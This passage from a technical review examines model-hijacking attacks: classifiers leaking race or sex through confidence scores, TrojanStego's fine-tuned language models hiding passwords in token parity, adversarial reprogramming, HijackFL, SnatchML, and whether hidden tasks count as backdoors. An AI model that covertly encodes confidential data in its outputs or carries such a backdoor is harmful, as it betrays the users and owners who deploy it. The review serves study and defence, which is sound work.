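The possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The cut-off at 0.5 always gives the right answer about the smile, and the company can also tell from the score whether the person is white. A score of 0.8, for instance, means a smiling person who isn't white.

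A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so if smiling is unrelated to race, a smile detector that outputs only a label and is always correct can't also reveal race. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The network has to control the score precisely to use all of that capacity, but one extra yes-or-no fact needs very little of it.

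This detector would be easy to spot, since no ordinary classifier returns only four scores. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore train standard networks to hide the fact in how confident they seem. Probabilities of 95% and 5% lead to the same label as 75% and 25%, but their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.29 bits in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The training loss is

L = β_y L_y ± β_s H

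where L_y is the usual loss for the original task, H is the entropy of the output, and β_y and β_s are adjustable weights. The sign is plus when s is 0 and minus when s is 1, so the network learns to be confident about one group and hesitant about the other. The company compares each answer's entropy with a threshold to recover s. A more general method trains a small decoder network together with the classifier, and also works for facts with more than two possible values.

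Malekzadeh and colleagues used CelebA to train smile detectors whose outputs secretly reveal whether the person is a man or a woman. They averaged their results over five training runs.

| Smile detector | What the company sees | Smile correct | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw scores | 92.15% | 68.20% |
| Hides sex in its confidence | Probabilities | 91.65% | 94.20% |
| Trained with a decoder | Raw scores | 92.36% | 97.21% |

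About two-thirds of the portraits show women, so the ordinary detector reveals little more about a person's sex than always guessing "woman" would. The last detector reveals it almost as accurately as a classifier trained only for that, which scored 97.67%, and recognises smiles as well as the ordinary one. Attributes that are harder to recognise leak less. Wavy hair, which a dedicated classifier recognised 77.3% of the time, leaked with at most 76.7% accuracy.

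Raw scores leak more than probabilities because the conversion to probabilities discards information. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raw scores of 3 and 1 give 88% and 12%, and so do 13 and 11. A company that sees the raw scores can use their overall level as an extra channel. The difference was large in a classifier that sorted faces into two age groups and secretly into five racial groups:

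| Version | Age correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 83.0% | 44.7% |
| Leak through raw scores | 83.1% | 72.5% |
| Leak through probabilities | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Leak through probabilities, more weight on race | 65.7% | 71.5% |

Users can't easily remove the leak by changing the model. Deleting up to half of a network's weights had little effect on its original task, and the hidden task often remained accurate too. Training a new model on the classifier's outputs can copy the leak. In one experiment, a smaller network was trained to imitate a smile detector's probabilities on unlabeled photographs. Its outputs revealed people's sex with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the original detector.

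Such a classifier's outputs can be unusually uncertain, which might reveal the leak, but the company can train it to be more confident. In a test with three age groups and three racial groups, the outputs of an ordinary classifier had an average entropy of 0.48 bits, and those of a leaking one had 0.63. Adding a penalty for uncertainty reduced the leaking classifier's entropy to 0.36 bits and lowered its accuracy on race by only one point, to 82%. Sending only the top label would stop most of the leak, but some users need the probabilities, for example to combine the answers of several services.

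### Secrets in the choice of words

Generated text can hold a much longer hidden message than a few scores can. In TrojanStego, an attack by Meier and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes an open language model and publishes it as, say, a good tool for summaries or emails. A company downloads it, runs it on confidential documents, and publishes or sends out the results. The attacker reads the leaked data from that text and needs no access to the company's computers, the prompts or the running model.

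The code resembles Ditto's two word sets but covers the whole vocabulary. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a number. An even number stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. The letter "o" is 01101111 in ASCII, the standard code for plain text, so the model has to write one even token, two odd, one even and four odd. A four-letter password takes 32 tokens. To teach the model this code, Meier and colleagues fine-tuned it on 405,181 answers to 100 prompts. Each example had a password in the prompt and the same password encoded in the answer.

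The passwords are described as 32-bit secrets, but they contain only 18.8 bits of information, or about 0.6 bits per token. Every lower-case letter in ASCII starts with 011, so 12 of the 32 bits are always the same, and the other 20 encode only 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords.

The attacker can read the password directly only if the model gets all 32 bits right. The table shows how often it did so for passwords that were not in the training data.

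| Model | Prompts from training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 78.0% | 59.7% |

The 87% applies to new passwords in familiar prompts, although the paper's abstract gives it as the result for new prompts. With new prompts, Llama still got 97.1% of the bits right, or almost one wrong bit per password on average. An attacker who has three texts with the same password can take a majority vote on each bit. In familiar prompts, this recovered 97% of passwords from Ministral and all of them from Llama.

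The tests also made the secret easy to find by placing each password after the word "Key" at the start of the prompt. When Meier and colleagues surrounded the password with a long unrelated text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%. Secrets in confidential documents are rarely labeled so clearly, so a useful attack would need a model that can identify which four letters in a report are worth leaking.

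The disguise is also weak. Three people compared pairs of answers, one from a clean model and one from a leaking model, and their majority vote told them apart correctly in 91% of cases for Llama and 86% for Ministral, compared with 50% for guessing. When they judged single answers, they were right about 80% of the time. They noticed odd spellings and capital letters, which appear when the best token has the wrong kind of number. An unsuspecting employee would probably notice less than these readers, who knew what to look for, but the results hardly support the abstract's claim that the models can evade human detection. The company might also notice that the model performs worse. Llama's scores fell by 11.3% on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and Ministral's fell by 55.3% on a test of following precise instructions.

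Rewriting the text damages the message. Replacing a token flips its bit half the time, and adding or removing one shifts all the bits that follow. But the model repeats the password until the answer ends, and Llama's average answer of 147 tokens has room for four copies. If an editor replaced one token in ten without adding or removing any, each copy would have about a 19% chance of staying correct, and comparing the copies would repair many of the errors. A real paraphrase also changes the length and order of sentences, which is much harder to undo.

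Meier and colleagues decoded later parts of unchanged answers and got 96% to 98% of the bits right for Llama and 80% to 89% for Ministral. This shows that the later copies are usable if nobody has edited them. They didn't test paraphrased text, but they acknowledge that paraphrasing is an effective defence against the current code.

Further training on harmless examples quickly removes the leak. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and no password leaked intact. After 7,000, the share was 50%, as expected from chance. These examples came from the same collection of instructions as the attacker's prompts, so other texts might work more slowly. Still, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model could well remove the leak without knowing about it.

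## Repurposing a model that nobody has poisoned

All the attacks described so far put the hidden task into the network through its training data, training code or weights. Three others use an honestly trained model for a second task by changing only the inputs, or only how the attacker reads the outputs. Their results also matter for the poisoning studies, because anything a clean model already reveals can't be attributed to poisoning.

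### One frame for every picture

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made classifiers for ImageNet photographs read handwritten digits. The attacker places a 28-pixel-wide digit in the middle of a 299-pixel-wide picture and fills the rest with a coloured pattern that is the same for every digit. The classifier outputs one of its first ten labels, and the attacker uses a private table to convert that label into a digit. In a version that counts white squares, "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten.

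The formula for the finished picture is

X = X̃ + tanh(W ⊙ M)

X̃ is the large picture with only the digit in it. W is a table of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and M is a mask with 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values the classifiers expect. The attacker adjusts W to minimise

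−log p(m(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²

where m(y) is the label that stands for the digit y, and p is the probability the classifier gives it. The second term keeps the numbers in W small, which helps the frame work on new digits. This is ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and about 266,000 numbers in the frame change instead.

The attack would fail on a purely linear model, because the output would be a weighted sum of all the pixels and the frame would add the same constant whatever the digit. But neural networks contain neurons that can switch off. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x + θ), where x comes from the digit and lies between 0 and 1, and θ comes from the frame. The neuron passes x on when θ = 0 and always outputs 0 when θ = −1. The frame can therefore control which neurons respond to the digit.

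Elsayed and colleagues tested six networks. Accuracy on new digits was between 95.0% and 97.5%, and the networks counted squares correctly at least 97.6% of the time. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 objects, at 59% to 69%. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way left accuracy at about 97%, so the networks can't have relied on any resemblance between digits and photographs. The networks' original training mattered, though. With random weights, five of the six classified only 10% to 45% of the digits correctly, and the sixth classified 93%. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the random weights may have been badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) quotes a finding by Zheng and colleagues that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks, and treats the role of training as a central question.

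To run the second task, the attacker only adds the frame and looks up the top label, so the victim's computer does nearly all the work. This suits parasitic computing better than the poisoning attacks on images do, because those need a private network to disguise every query. But adjusting W requires the victim's weights, and an attacker who has those can run the model on their own computer. The attack makes most sense against a service that hosts a publicly available model. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of reprogramming a hosted photo classifier to solve captchas for opening spam accounts.

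### HijackFL: clean updates, altered queries

In federated learning, a server averages the changes that clients make to a shared model's weights. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes HijackFL, an attack by one malicious client. The client trains honestly, sends clean updates, and alters only its own queries once the model is in service. The "hijacked" model in the results is therefore the clean model, with the same accuracy on the original task. By taking part in training, the client gets a late version of the shared model, which is close enough to the final one for preparing the attack.

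The client uses this version to compute a pattern, or cloak, for each hidden class. It blends the cloak δ with a picture x in equal parts, which gives 0.5x + 0.5δ. The cloak for the digit 3 has to make 3s look like one original label to the network, for example "cat", and make all other digits look like a spare label, for example "truck". The client adjusts it to minimise

‖Φ(cloaked 3) − Φ_cat‖ + 1.2 ‖Φ(other cloaked digit) − Φ_truck‖

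Here Φ gives the features the network computes before its last layer, and Φ_cat and Φ_truck are features that make the network almost certain of those labels. Each cloak turns the model into a detector for one digit. To read an unknown digit, the client sends it once with each cloak and compares the returned probabilities, so distinguishing nine possible digits takes nine queries.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients for 200 rounds, and the malicious client computed its cloaks in round 150. With nine classes in each task, the final model identified 92.75% of digits and 75.45% of traffic signs. For MobileNet-V2, the figures were 59.03% and 50.60%. When the client poisoned the ResNet-18 instead, the final model identified around 10% of digits, no better than guessing, because later updates from honest clients removed the effect. The client seems to have poisoned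 the model only in round 150, so poisoning it in more rounds might work better.

Li and colleagues also tried a single cloak for all classes, which they treat as a test of adversarial reprogramming, and got only 11% to 12% accuracy. With all ten digits, both networks scored exactly 11.35%, the share of 1s among MNIST's test images, so they probably gave the same answer every time. This isn't a fair test of the older attack, because Li and colleagues ran only 100 iterations and blended the pattern over the digit, whereas Elsayed and colleagues trained their frames for at least 60,000 steps and left the digit uncovered.

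### SnatchML: comparing scores with a reference

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, change neither the model nor the queries. Their attacker collects labelled reference samples for the hidden task, runs them through the model, and keeps the results. For a new sample x, the answer is the label of the reference with the most similar result:

answer(x) = ℓ_p, where p = arg min_i d(ζ(x_i), ζ(x))

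The x_i are the references, the ℓ_i are their labels, and d is a distance measure. ζ is either the model's full list of raw scores or, if the attacker can look inside the model, the values in one of its inner layers.

Suppose an emotion recogniser gives scores for "happy", "sad" and "angry". A reference picture of Ana gets (4, 1, 0) and one of Ben gets (3, 0, 2). A new picture gets (3.9, 0.8, 0.4). The model labels all three pictures "happy", but the new scores are 0.46 from Ana's and 2.0 from Ben's, so the attacker concludes that the new picture shows Ana. Because the scores vary continuously, the attacker can distinguish more people than the model has labels.

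The attacker, who may be a customer or the model's owner, could use an emotion recogniser from a reputable vendor to identify people on camera. This is a problem for rules that judge a model by its intended task. In principle, one reference per class is enough, but some of the experiments evidently used more, since the paper's examples include several near matches from the same age group.

Ghorbel and colleagues trained four emotion recognisers on CK+, a collection of videos of facial expressions, and used them to identify 85 people from that collection in new images. The best network's first guess was right more than 40% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing and 98% for a network trained openly on both tasks. Two networks also identified the 40 people in the Olivetti collection, whom they had never seen, more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

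The paper's compression results include lower figures for what appear to be the same attacks. In those results, the small convolutional network that did best on CK+ identifies 33% of the people from internal features and 30% from scores. On Olivetti the figures are 56% and 32%, and MobileNet stays below 8% either way. Ghorbel and colleagues don't explain the difference. The paper also reports about 100% for nine celebrities, but the attack only had to match edited copies, because an image generator had made the emotional pictures from the neutral portraits used as references.

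Traits that many people share are harder to infer. Ghorbel and colleagues trained four types of network on UTKFace, a collection of 20,000 portraits, to predict age group, gender or ethnic group, and then used each network to infer the other two.

| Inferred trait | Guessing | From scores | From internal features | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (6 groups) | 16.6% | 28.8–36.9% | 34.6–45.2% | 61.5–67.5% |
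| Gender | 50% | 52.9–61.2% | 54.1–62.7% | 84.3–88.4% |
| Ethnicity (5 groups) | 20% | 26.6–38.4% | 31.0–41.5% | 69.8–76.6% |

The results for gender are weak. Even the best one closes only about a third of the gap between guessing and a network trained on both tasks. A likely reason is that two pictures of the same person usually look alike, while a man may look more like some of the women among the references than like the men. The results for ethnicity may be weak too. If one group made up more than 42% of the portraits, always guessing that group would be more accurate than any of these results.

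Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays were tested on distinguishing viral from bacterial infections, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A ResNet-9 reached 76% accuracy from its two scores and 79% from its features. It may simply detect one type of infection with higher confidence. The two other networks with detailed results reached 75% and 79% from features but only 54% from scores, so a customer who sees only their scores would learn little about the type of infection.

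The attack also works on heart recordings. It used the scores from a classifier for irregular heartbeats to identify people from a group of 90 with 29.7% accuracy. The paper gives the accuracy of random guessing as 0.11%, but one in 90 is 1.1%.

### Excess capacity or random projection

Ghorbel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that networks use their spare capacity to learn other things, so an emotion recogniser also learns to tell people apart. The second covers unrelated tasks, where the original training can't have taught the network anything specific to the new task. Even a network with random weights may preserve enough of the differences between inputs for the attacker to sort them. The results on unrelated tasks help to test both ideas. Each cell gives accuracy from scores, then from features.

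| Hidden task | Guessing | MobileNet trained on ImageNet | MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 | Untrained small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10% | 85% / 86% | 57% / 58% | 30% / 80% |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 14% / 15% | 6% / 7% | 2.3% / 5% |
| Emotions (CK+) | 16.6% | 53% / 48% | 51% / 44% | 42% / 48% |
| People (CK+) | 1.1% | 57% / 68% | 49% / 49% | 47% / 67% |
| People (Olivetti) | 2.5% | 73% / 76% | 43% / 49% | not given |

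(In the paper, the column headings for the last network read "Trained on CK+", but the caption describes it as randomly initialised. The caption is probably right, because a network trained on those emotions should recognise far more than 48% of them.)

The untrained network identifies 67% of the people in CK+ from features, more than the emotion recognisers do, which is a problem for the first explanation. Training on emotions seems to have removed information about identity. This makes sense because a good emotion recogniser should give the same answer whoever is smiling.

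Network size affects the attack inconsistently. Making the small convolutional network a quarter wider improved its identification of people in CK+ by about 13%, but widening it more had no further effect. As a possible defence, Ghorbel and colleagues also shrank a ResNet-9 to a tenth of its width, which leaves roughly a hundredth of its weights. Its accuracy at recognising emotions fell only from 93.7% to 93.5%, and it still identified 29% of the people in CK+ from its features. On Olivetti, the identification rate fell from 48% to 36%. Excess capacity may therefore help the attack, but it isn't necessary.

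The second explanation draws on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For any n points in a space with many dimensions, there is a linear projection P into a space with far fewer dimensions that roughly preserves all the distances between them:

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Pu − Pv‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

for every pair of points u and v. A suitable random projection will usually do. The number of dimensions it needs grows with ln(n)/ε², so a smaller error ε takes more of them. Neural networks aren't linear, and Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma can't rigorously explain their results. They also cite a 2016 proof by Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein that deep networks with random weights preserve much of the structure of distances.

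If this explanation is right, inner layers with many values should preserve more information than a short list of scores does. The untrained network fits this prediction, with 80% of digits classified correctly from its features and 30% from its scores. MobileNet trained on ImageNet also fits, because it has 1,000 scores and they work about as well as its features. MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit, because it has only ten scores and they also work about as well as its features.

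Random projection would also explain why untrained networks work for SnatchML but mostly fail for adversarial reprogramming. A reprogrammed network has to turn each digit into the right label, whereas SnatchML only needs similar pictures to produce similar numbers. But if the network only preserves distances between pictures, the attacker could compare the original pixels instead of using the model. Ghorbel and colleagues don't report how well that works, so high scores on digits and on portraits taken under similar conditions are weak evidence of what the victim's model contributes.

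### A missing control in the poisoning studies

A hijacked model's success rate on the hidden task includes whatever success was already possible with a clean model's outputs. To measure how much poisoning added, the experimenter has to run a control experiment that sends the same hidden-task samples to a clean model and decodes its outputs as well as possible.

Suppose a clean object classifier receives 100 handwritten 3s and 100 8s. It labels 70 of the 3s and 20 of the 8s "frog", and all the others "bird". Reading "frog" as 3 and "bird" as 8 gives 70 + 80 = 150 correct answers, or 75%. If a poisoned classifier scored 90%, poisoning would account for only 15 of the 40 points above guessing. (A real test would choose the table on one set of samples and measure accuracy on another.)

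The poisoning studies seem not to have run this control. Salem and colleagues and Shi and colleagues compare the hijacked model with a clean one on the original task. That comparison measures utility, not what the clean model reveals about the hidden task. Salem and colleagues also report 10% accuracy on plain digits, but this can't replace the control because it comes from the hijacked model and depends on the attacker's table. In the example above, the reverse table would give 25%, although the labels reveal just as much.

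Two related studies offer partial evidence on how well an unpoisoned model can be repurposed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a clean people counter on their face-recognition task, but its low score also depends on a fixed table. Malekzadeh and colleagues come closest, because they also measured how much an ordinary age classifier's raw scores reveal about race. Training a classifier to leak race added about 28 points.

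Some evidence suggests that clean models already sort hidden-task samples. Before computing cloaks, Li and colleagues send uncloaked hidden-task pictures to their copy of the clean model and pair each class with a label the model often gives it. For traffic signs on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate from 43.85% with arbitrary pairs to 75.45%. Ghorbel and colleagues classified 57% of digits correctly from the scores of a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. That is about halfway between guessing and the 99% that Salem and colleagues achieved by poisoning one.

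That comparison favors the clean model, because SnatchML uses all ten scores and undisguised digits, while the poisoning attacker sees only the top label for a disguised digit. A fair control must give both attackers the same access. Attacks on clean models vary widely in how much access they require.

| Attack | Needed in advance | Needed from each query | Limit on hidden classes |
|---|---|---|---|
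| Adversarial reprogramming | The model's weights | The top label | Number of labels |
| HijackFL | A late copy of the shared model | Probabilities, with one query per hidden class | One fewer than the labels when one is kept spare |
| SnatchML from scores | Reference samples | All or many raw scores | None |
| SnatchML from features | Reference samples | Values from an inner layer | None |

With an ImageNet classifier, SnatchML became more accurate as the attacker saw more of the 1,000 scores, up to about 100 scores. A service that returns only the top label would reveal less, so the clean-model control might lower the results of Salem and colleagues only slightly. The correction is probably small too for Ditto, the attack on text generators. With a tenth of the usual poison, the translator classified film reviews barely better than chance, so a clean translator's choice of words presumably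 reveals almost nothing about a review when read with the same code.

The control could matter most for *Vera Verto*, because the attacker's own software sorts the sentences before turning them into pictures. A clean image classifier might label the pictures differently depending on how the software sorted the sentences, and an attacker who found such a pattern would need less poisoned data, or none.

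## Whether a hidden task is a backdoor

Researchers disagree about whether a hidden task is a backdoor. Hidden tasks and backdoors usually enter a model in the same ways, but a standard backdoor produces one fixed output, whereas a hidden task's output depends on the input. The label matters because many tools for finding backdoors look only for a fixed output and can miss a hidden task, yet an owner who has used such a tool may tell customers that the model has no backdoors.

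### Four positions

Salem and colleagues treat the backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the attacker's task is only to give every input with the trigger the same label.

Li and colleagues, who designed HijackFL, accept this only "to some extent". They say that a hijacked model performs "an entirely different task, regardless of the original one", and conclude that hijacking is harder to achieve. They also describe hijacking as a class of training-time attacks, though their own attack isn't one, because it alters only the queries.

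Shi and colleagues write that Osmosis Distillation "is not a backdoor attack", because it uses no trigger and doesn't aim to cause misclassification. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that malicious input makes the model trigger the hidden task.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define backdoors broadly enough to include hidden tasks. They call a model backdoored if it supports a second, adversarial task on a second set of inputs. In their definition, a backdoor that always produces a fixed label is the case where that task has only one possible answer. Salem and colleagues describe nearly the same relationship with the names reversed, calling the general category hijacking.

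The wide definition also covers backdoors that work on inputs nobody has altered. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier to label any film review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive. A reviewer who mentions Wood activates the backdoor, usually without knowing it. The classifier labeled 98% of reviews with his name as positive, compared with 53% for a clean model, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%.

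### Two recent taxonomies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which offers the report's terms as a basis for other standards. The report's index has no entry for model hijacking, so a hidden task has to be classified under another heading.

Many hidden tasks would count as backdoors under the definition in their glossary. It defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model perform "an adversary-selected behaviour" on inputs that follow a backdoor pattern, and that behaviour could be a whole task. The pattern is a transformation of a sample or an insertion into it. The chapter on predictive models uses a narrower definition, in which the pattern is meant to cause misclassification.

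That chapter also describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The Chameleon attack of 2022 also requires both, because the attacker disguises the poisoned training samples and then every query. Either Chameleon is a backdoor attack in NIST's scheme, or the chapter's statement is wrong.

The attacker's goals are harder to match. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues list three kinds of violation:

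- **Availability:** other users can't get timely answers.
- **Integrity:** the model fails at its intended job and gives outputs that suit the attacker.
- **Privacy:** the attacker learns restricted information, for example about the training data.

Parasitic computing fits none of them well. Other users still get timely and mostly correct answers, and the attacker may learn nothing secret. Integrity comes closest. An object classifier that labels a disguised truck "cat" has made an error, but it has no correct label for a plain handwritten digit, so it is unclear what would count as an error on one. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth violation, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system. Getting a chatbot to do a hidden task that its owner had blocked would count as misuse.

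*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on language models by properties such as how the attacker gets in, the phase of attack and how long the effect lasts. It classes a backdoor as data poisoning with a hidden trigger. In its example, an attacker puts bomb-making instructions into web pages about a Swiss dish, so that a model trained on those pages gives the instructions to people who ask for the recipe.

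Ditto, the attack on translators and summarisers, has most of the properties that Villa and colleagues list for backdoors. It works through training data, takes effect during learning and persists in the finished model. None of the properties records whether the output is fixed or depends on the input, so the scheme can't separate a hidden task from an ordinary backdoor. (Their category "instruction hijacking" is unrelated, since it covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, which leave the model unchanged.)

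### From a fixed label to a second function

The relationship is easier to see in symbols. Write o(x) for the right answer to the original task, h(x) for the right answer to the hidden task, and m for the label mapping. An ideal hijacked classifier f satisfies

f(x) = o(x) for every x in X

f(x) = m(h(x)) for every x in X*

where X is the set of ordinary inputs and X* is the set of inputs for the hidden task. A narrow backdoor satisfies the same equations if X* contains the inputs with the trigger and h gives the same answer for all of them. The second equation then becomes

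f(x) = t for every x in X*

where t is the label the attacker chose. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, for example, t was "hen". Changing a single pixel made an ImageNet classifier give that label to 99% of photographs.

A Chameleon attack would become a narrow backdoor if the attacker poisoned the training set only with disguised 3s, all labelled "cat". The network would no longer need to tell digits apart. It could learn to output "cat" whenever it detected the disguise, and would then probably output "cat" for a disguised 7 too.

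Some behaviour lies between a constant and a separate task. When triggered, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's number reader turns 73 into 10. The output varies, but it depends only on the original answer:

h(x) = s(o(x))

where s adds the digits. Anyone who knows that the picture shows 73 can work out the 10 without the backdoor. Their people counter is different. Two photographs that each show one person have the same original answer, "1", but the hidden answers differ if they show different people. No rule s can turn the count into a name.

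This gives a precise meaning to the "entirely different task" that Li and colleagues require: the hidden answer must contain something about the input that the original answer leaves out. A constant answer contains nothing about the input, so a narrow backdoor is useless for parasitic computing, because the attacker knows the answer before sending the query. The backdoor is useful to the attacker for its effect on someone else, such as a driver whose car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

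### Three questions for each design

The designs are easier to distinguish by whether someone implanted the behaviour, what activates it, and whether the result is one fixed output or depends on the input than by the word "backdoor".

| Design | Implanted? | Activated by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hen" classifier | Yes | One pixel | One label |
| Ed Wood reviews | Yes | A name in the text | One label |
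| Number reader that adds | Yes | A pattern in the corner | Function of the original answer |
| People counter | Yes | One pixel | Separate function |
| Naive attack with plain digits | Yes | The kind of picture | Separate function |
| Chameleon | Yes | The disguise | Separate function |
| Ditto | Yes | The kind of text | Separate function |
| TrojanNet | Yes | A key that rearranges the weights | Separate function |
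| HijackFL | No | A cloak added to the query | Separate function |
| SnatchML | No | Nothing | Separate function |

The question about implanting is necessary because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's formal definition, read literally, covers models that no attacker has changed. For example, the clean ImageNet classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed to read digits support an adversarial task on a second set of inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude such cases elsewhere in their paper, where they write that a backdoor attacker has to change the model, while an attacker who uses adversarial examples doesn't.

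Deciding whether someone implanted a behaviour can be difficult when the attacker decodes the output with a program d. The condition for a successful hidden task is then

d(f(x)) = h(x) for every x in X*

For a classifier, the decoder d looks up the label in the attacker's table, but d can also perform most of the hidden task itself. Someone who reads German can tell from any good translation whether a film review is positive, so every good translation model, even a clean one, meets the condition if d is a capable reader. Comparison with a clean model settles such cases, because only an improvement over that model with the same decoder counts as implanted. A German-speaking reader would do about equally well with a hijacked translation model and a clean one, whereas Ditto's word-counting program should do much better with the hijacked one.

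### Hard cases

Chameleon's disguise is different for every pair of pictures, unlike a fixed patch. It still works like a trigger, because the hijacked object classifier classifies disguised digits well but does no better than guessing on plain ones. The network may fail on plain digits only because it was not trained on any, but the attacker still controls whether the hidden task runs by applying the disguise or leaving it off. The Camouflager also transforms a sample, as a backdoor pattern must under NIST's glossary.

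Someone can move a yellow square from one picture to another and get the same label each time. The disguise, however, carries both the digit and the signal to classify it, so the trigger can't be separated from the digit. The trigger therefore depends on the input, and Chameleon is a backdoor in the wide sense.

Osmosis Distillation uses a similar disguise, so Shi and colleagues' claim that it needs no trigger holds only if the model can also classify plain samples. Otherwise, the disguise is itself a trigger. They define the success rate as accuracy on "the hijacking test set", which could mean plain digits or disguised ones.

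The claim that the attack seeks no misclassification holds from the attacker's point of view, since "cat" is the correct code for a 3, but an owner who looks at the logs would see a truck misclassified as a cat.

Ditto is harder to classify because its attacker doesn't alter the query, and only the decoding method is secret. The Ed Wood backdoor also works on unaltered text, so one could call the film review itself the trigger.

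The comparison is weak, though. The attacker chose Wood's name to separate the reviews the classifier should get wrong from those it should get right. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that inputs with such a feature must be rare, because the two tasks assign them different labels. A translation can be acceptable and contain the hidden answer at the same time, so Ditto works without a trigger. The attacker would not mind if the hidden task ran on every text. Calling Ditto a backdoor makes the term too broad, and the same is true of classifiers that reveal private facts through their confidence scores on every photograph.

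TrojanNet has a switch, but it acts on the weights instead of the input, so examining the queries would reveal nothing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe such models as backdoored, although they formally define a backdoor by a feature of the input.

SnatchML implants nothing in the model and leaves the queries unaltered. HijackFL also leaves the model unchanged, but its cloaks activate the second task much as a trigger would. Neither is a backdoor under any definition that requires a change to the model. Salem and colleagues' claim that backdoors are a special case of hijacking holds for hijacking that implants a task, but the term now also covers attacks on clean models.

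### Wide or narrow

The best argument for a wide definition of a backdoor is that attackers can implant a behaviour the same way whether or not its output is constant. An attacker who can poison training data with stop signs can also poison it with disguised digits, and malicious training code can add a loss term for either kind of behaviour. Defenders who think only of fixed labels may fail to stop attackers from implanting whole tasks the same way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed their definition partly because existing defences assumed simple triggers and outputs.

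The term "backdoor" is also now used more broadly. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* applies it to a case where three random words make a language model answer in French. The answer is different for every request, so a definition that requires one fixed output would exclude this case. NIST's phrase "adversary-selected behaviour" already covers such cases.

A narrow definition has the advantage of being testable. A detector can search for a patch that sends every picture to one label, but not for every possible second task. The wide definition also barely limits what counts as a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the second set of inputs by a rule that returns 1 when the backdoor feature is present and 0 otherwise, and such a rule exists for any set of inputs. For the naive attack, the rule could be "the picture shows a digit". Every kind of input that a model handles differently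 would then have a trigger.

An attack that forces a fixed wrong label tends to harm mainly the people who rely on the model's output, while a hidden task tends to harm mainly the model's owner. Calling both attacks backdoors can lead owners to overlook the risk to themselves.

A moderately wide definition seems best for naming attacks: a backdoor is an implanted behaviour that a feature of the input switches on, whether the result is one output or a function. Under this definition, the people counter and Chameleon are backdoors that run hidden tasks. Ditto runs a hidden task without a backdoor, and SnatchML extracts an answer from a model that has neither a hidden task nor a backdoor. But the narrow meaning is safer for reporting test results, because tests usually cover only that.

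### Defences, benchmarks and certificates

Most backdoor detectors depend on assumptions that hidden tasks break. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that makes a model give many pictures the same label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that such defences can find only universal triggers. A disguised 3 and a disguised 7 need different labels, so no single patch has to exist. Certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the output, doesn't help against Ditto, because Ditto's attacker doesn't change the input.

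The definition of a backdoor matters less for defences that block the ways an attacker can get a hidden task into a model. To stop malicious training code, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the calculations in each training step with a trusted record. Computing a second loss adds steps to those calculations, whether the loss trains the network to output "hen" or to recognise faces. This check does nothing against HijackFL or SnatchML, because these attacks don't implant any behaviour in the model.

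Benchmarks for fixed-label backdoors have a similar problem, because they can count a working hidden task as a failure. Villa and colleagues measure a backdoor's success by the share of triggered requests that produce a malicious result, which for a classifier usually means the attacker's chosen label. If a hijacked classifier read ten equally common digits perfectly, each label would appear for only 10% of the disguised pictures, so a benchmark that looks for one fixed label would score the attack at 10%. Measuring the hidden task's success correctly requires the true digit for each picture and the attacker's mapping from digits to labels, which a defender normally doesn't have.

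A certificate that a model has "no backdoors" may therefore rule out very little. Suppose the owner of an object classifier has searched for small trigger patches and found none. The classifier could still read disguised digits for an attacker, but a buyer would probably take the certificate to mean that the model does nothing hidden. A more honest certificate would name the test, for example "we found no small patch that sends most pictures to one label". To rule out implanted tasks more generally, the owner would also need evidence about where the training data, the code and any pretrained weights came from.

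SnatchML works on models trained without tampering, so even a perfect record of a model's origin wouldn't rule it out. To assess that risk, the owner has to measure what the model's outputs reveal beyond its stated task.

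## Detecting and removing a hidden task

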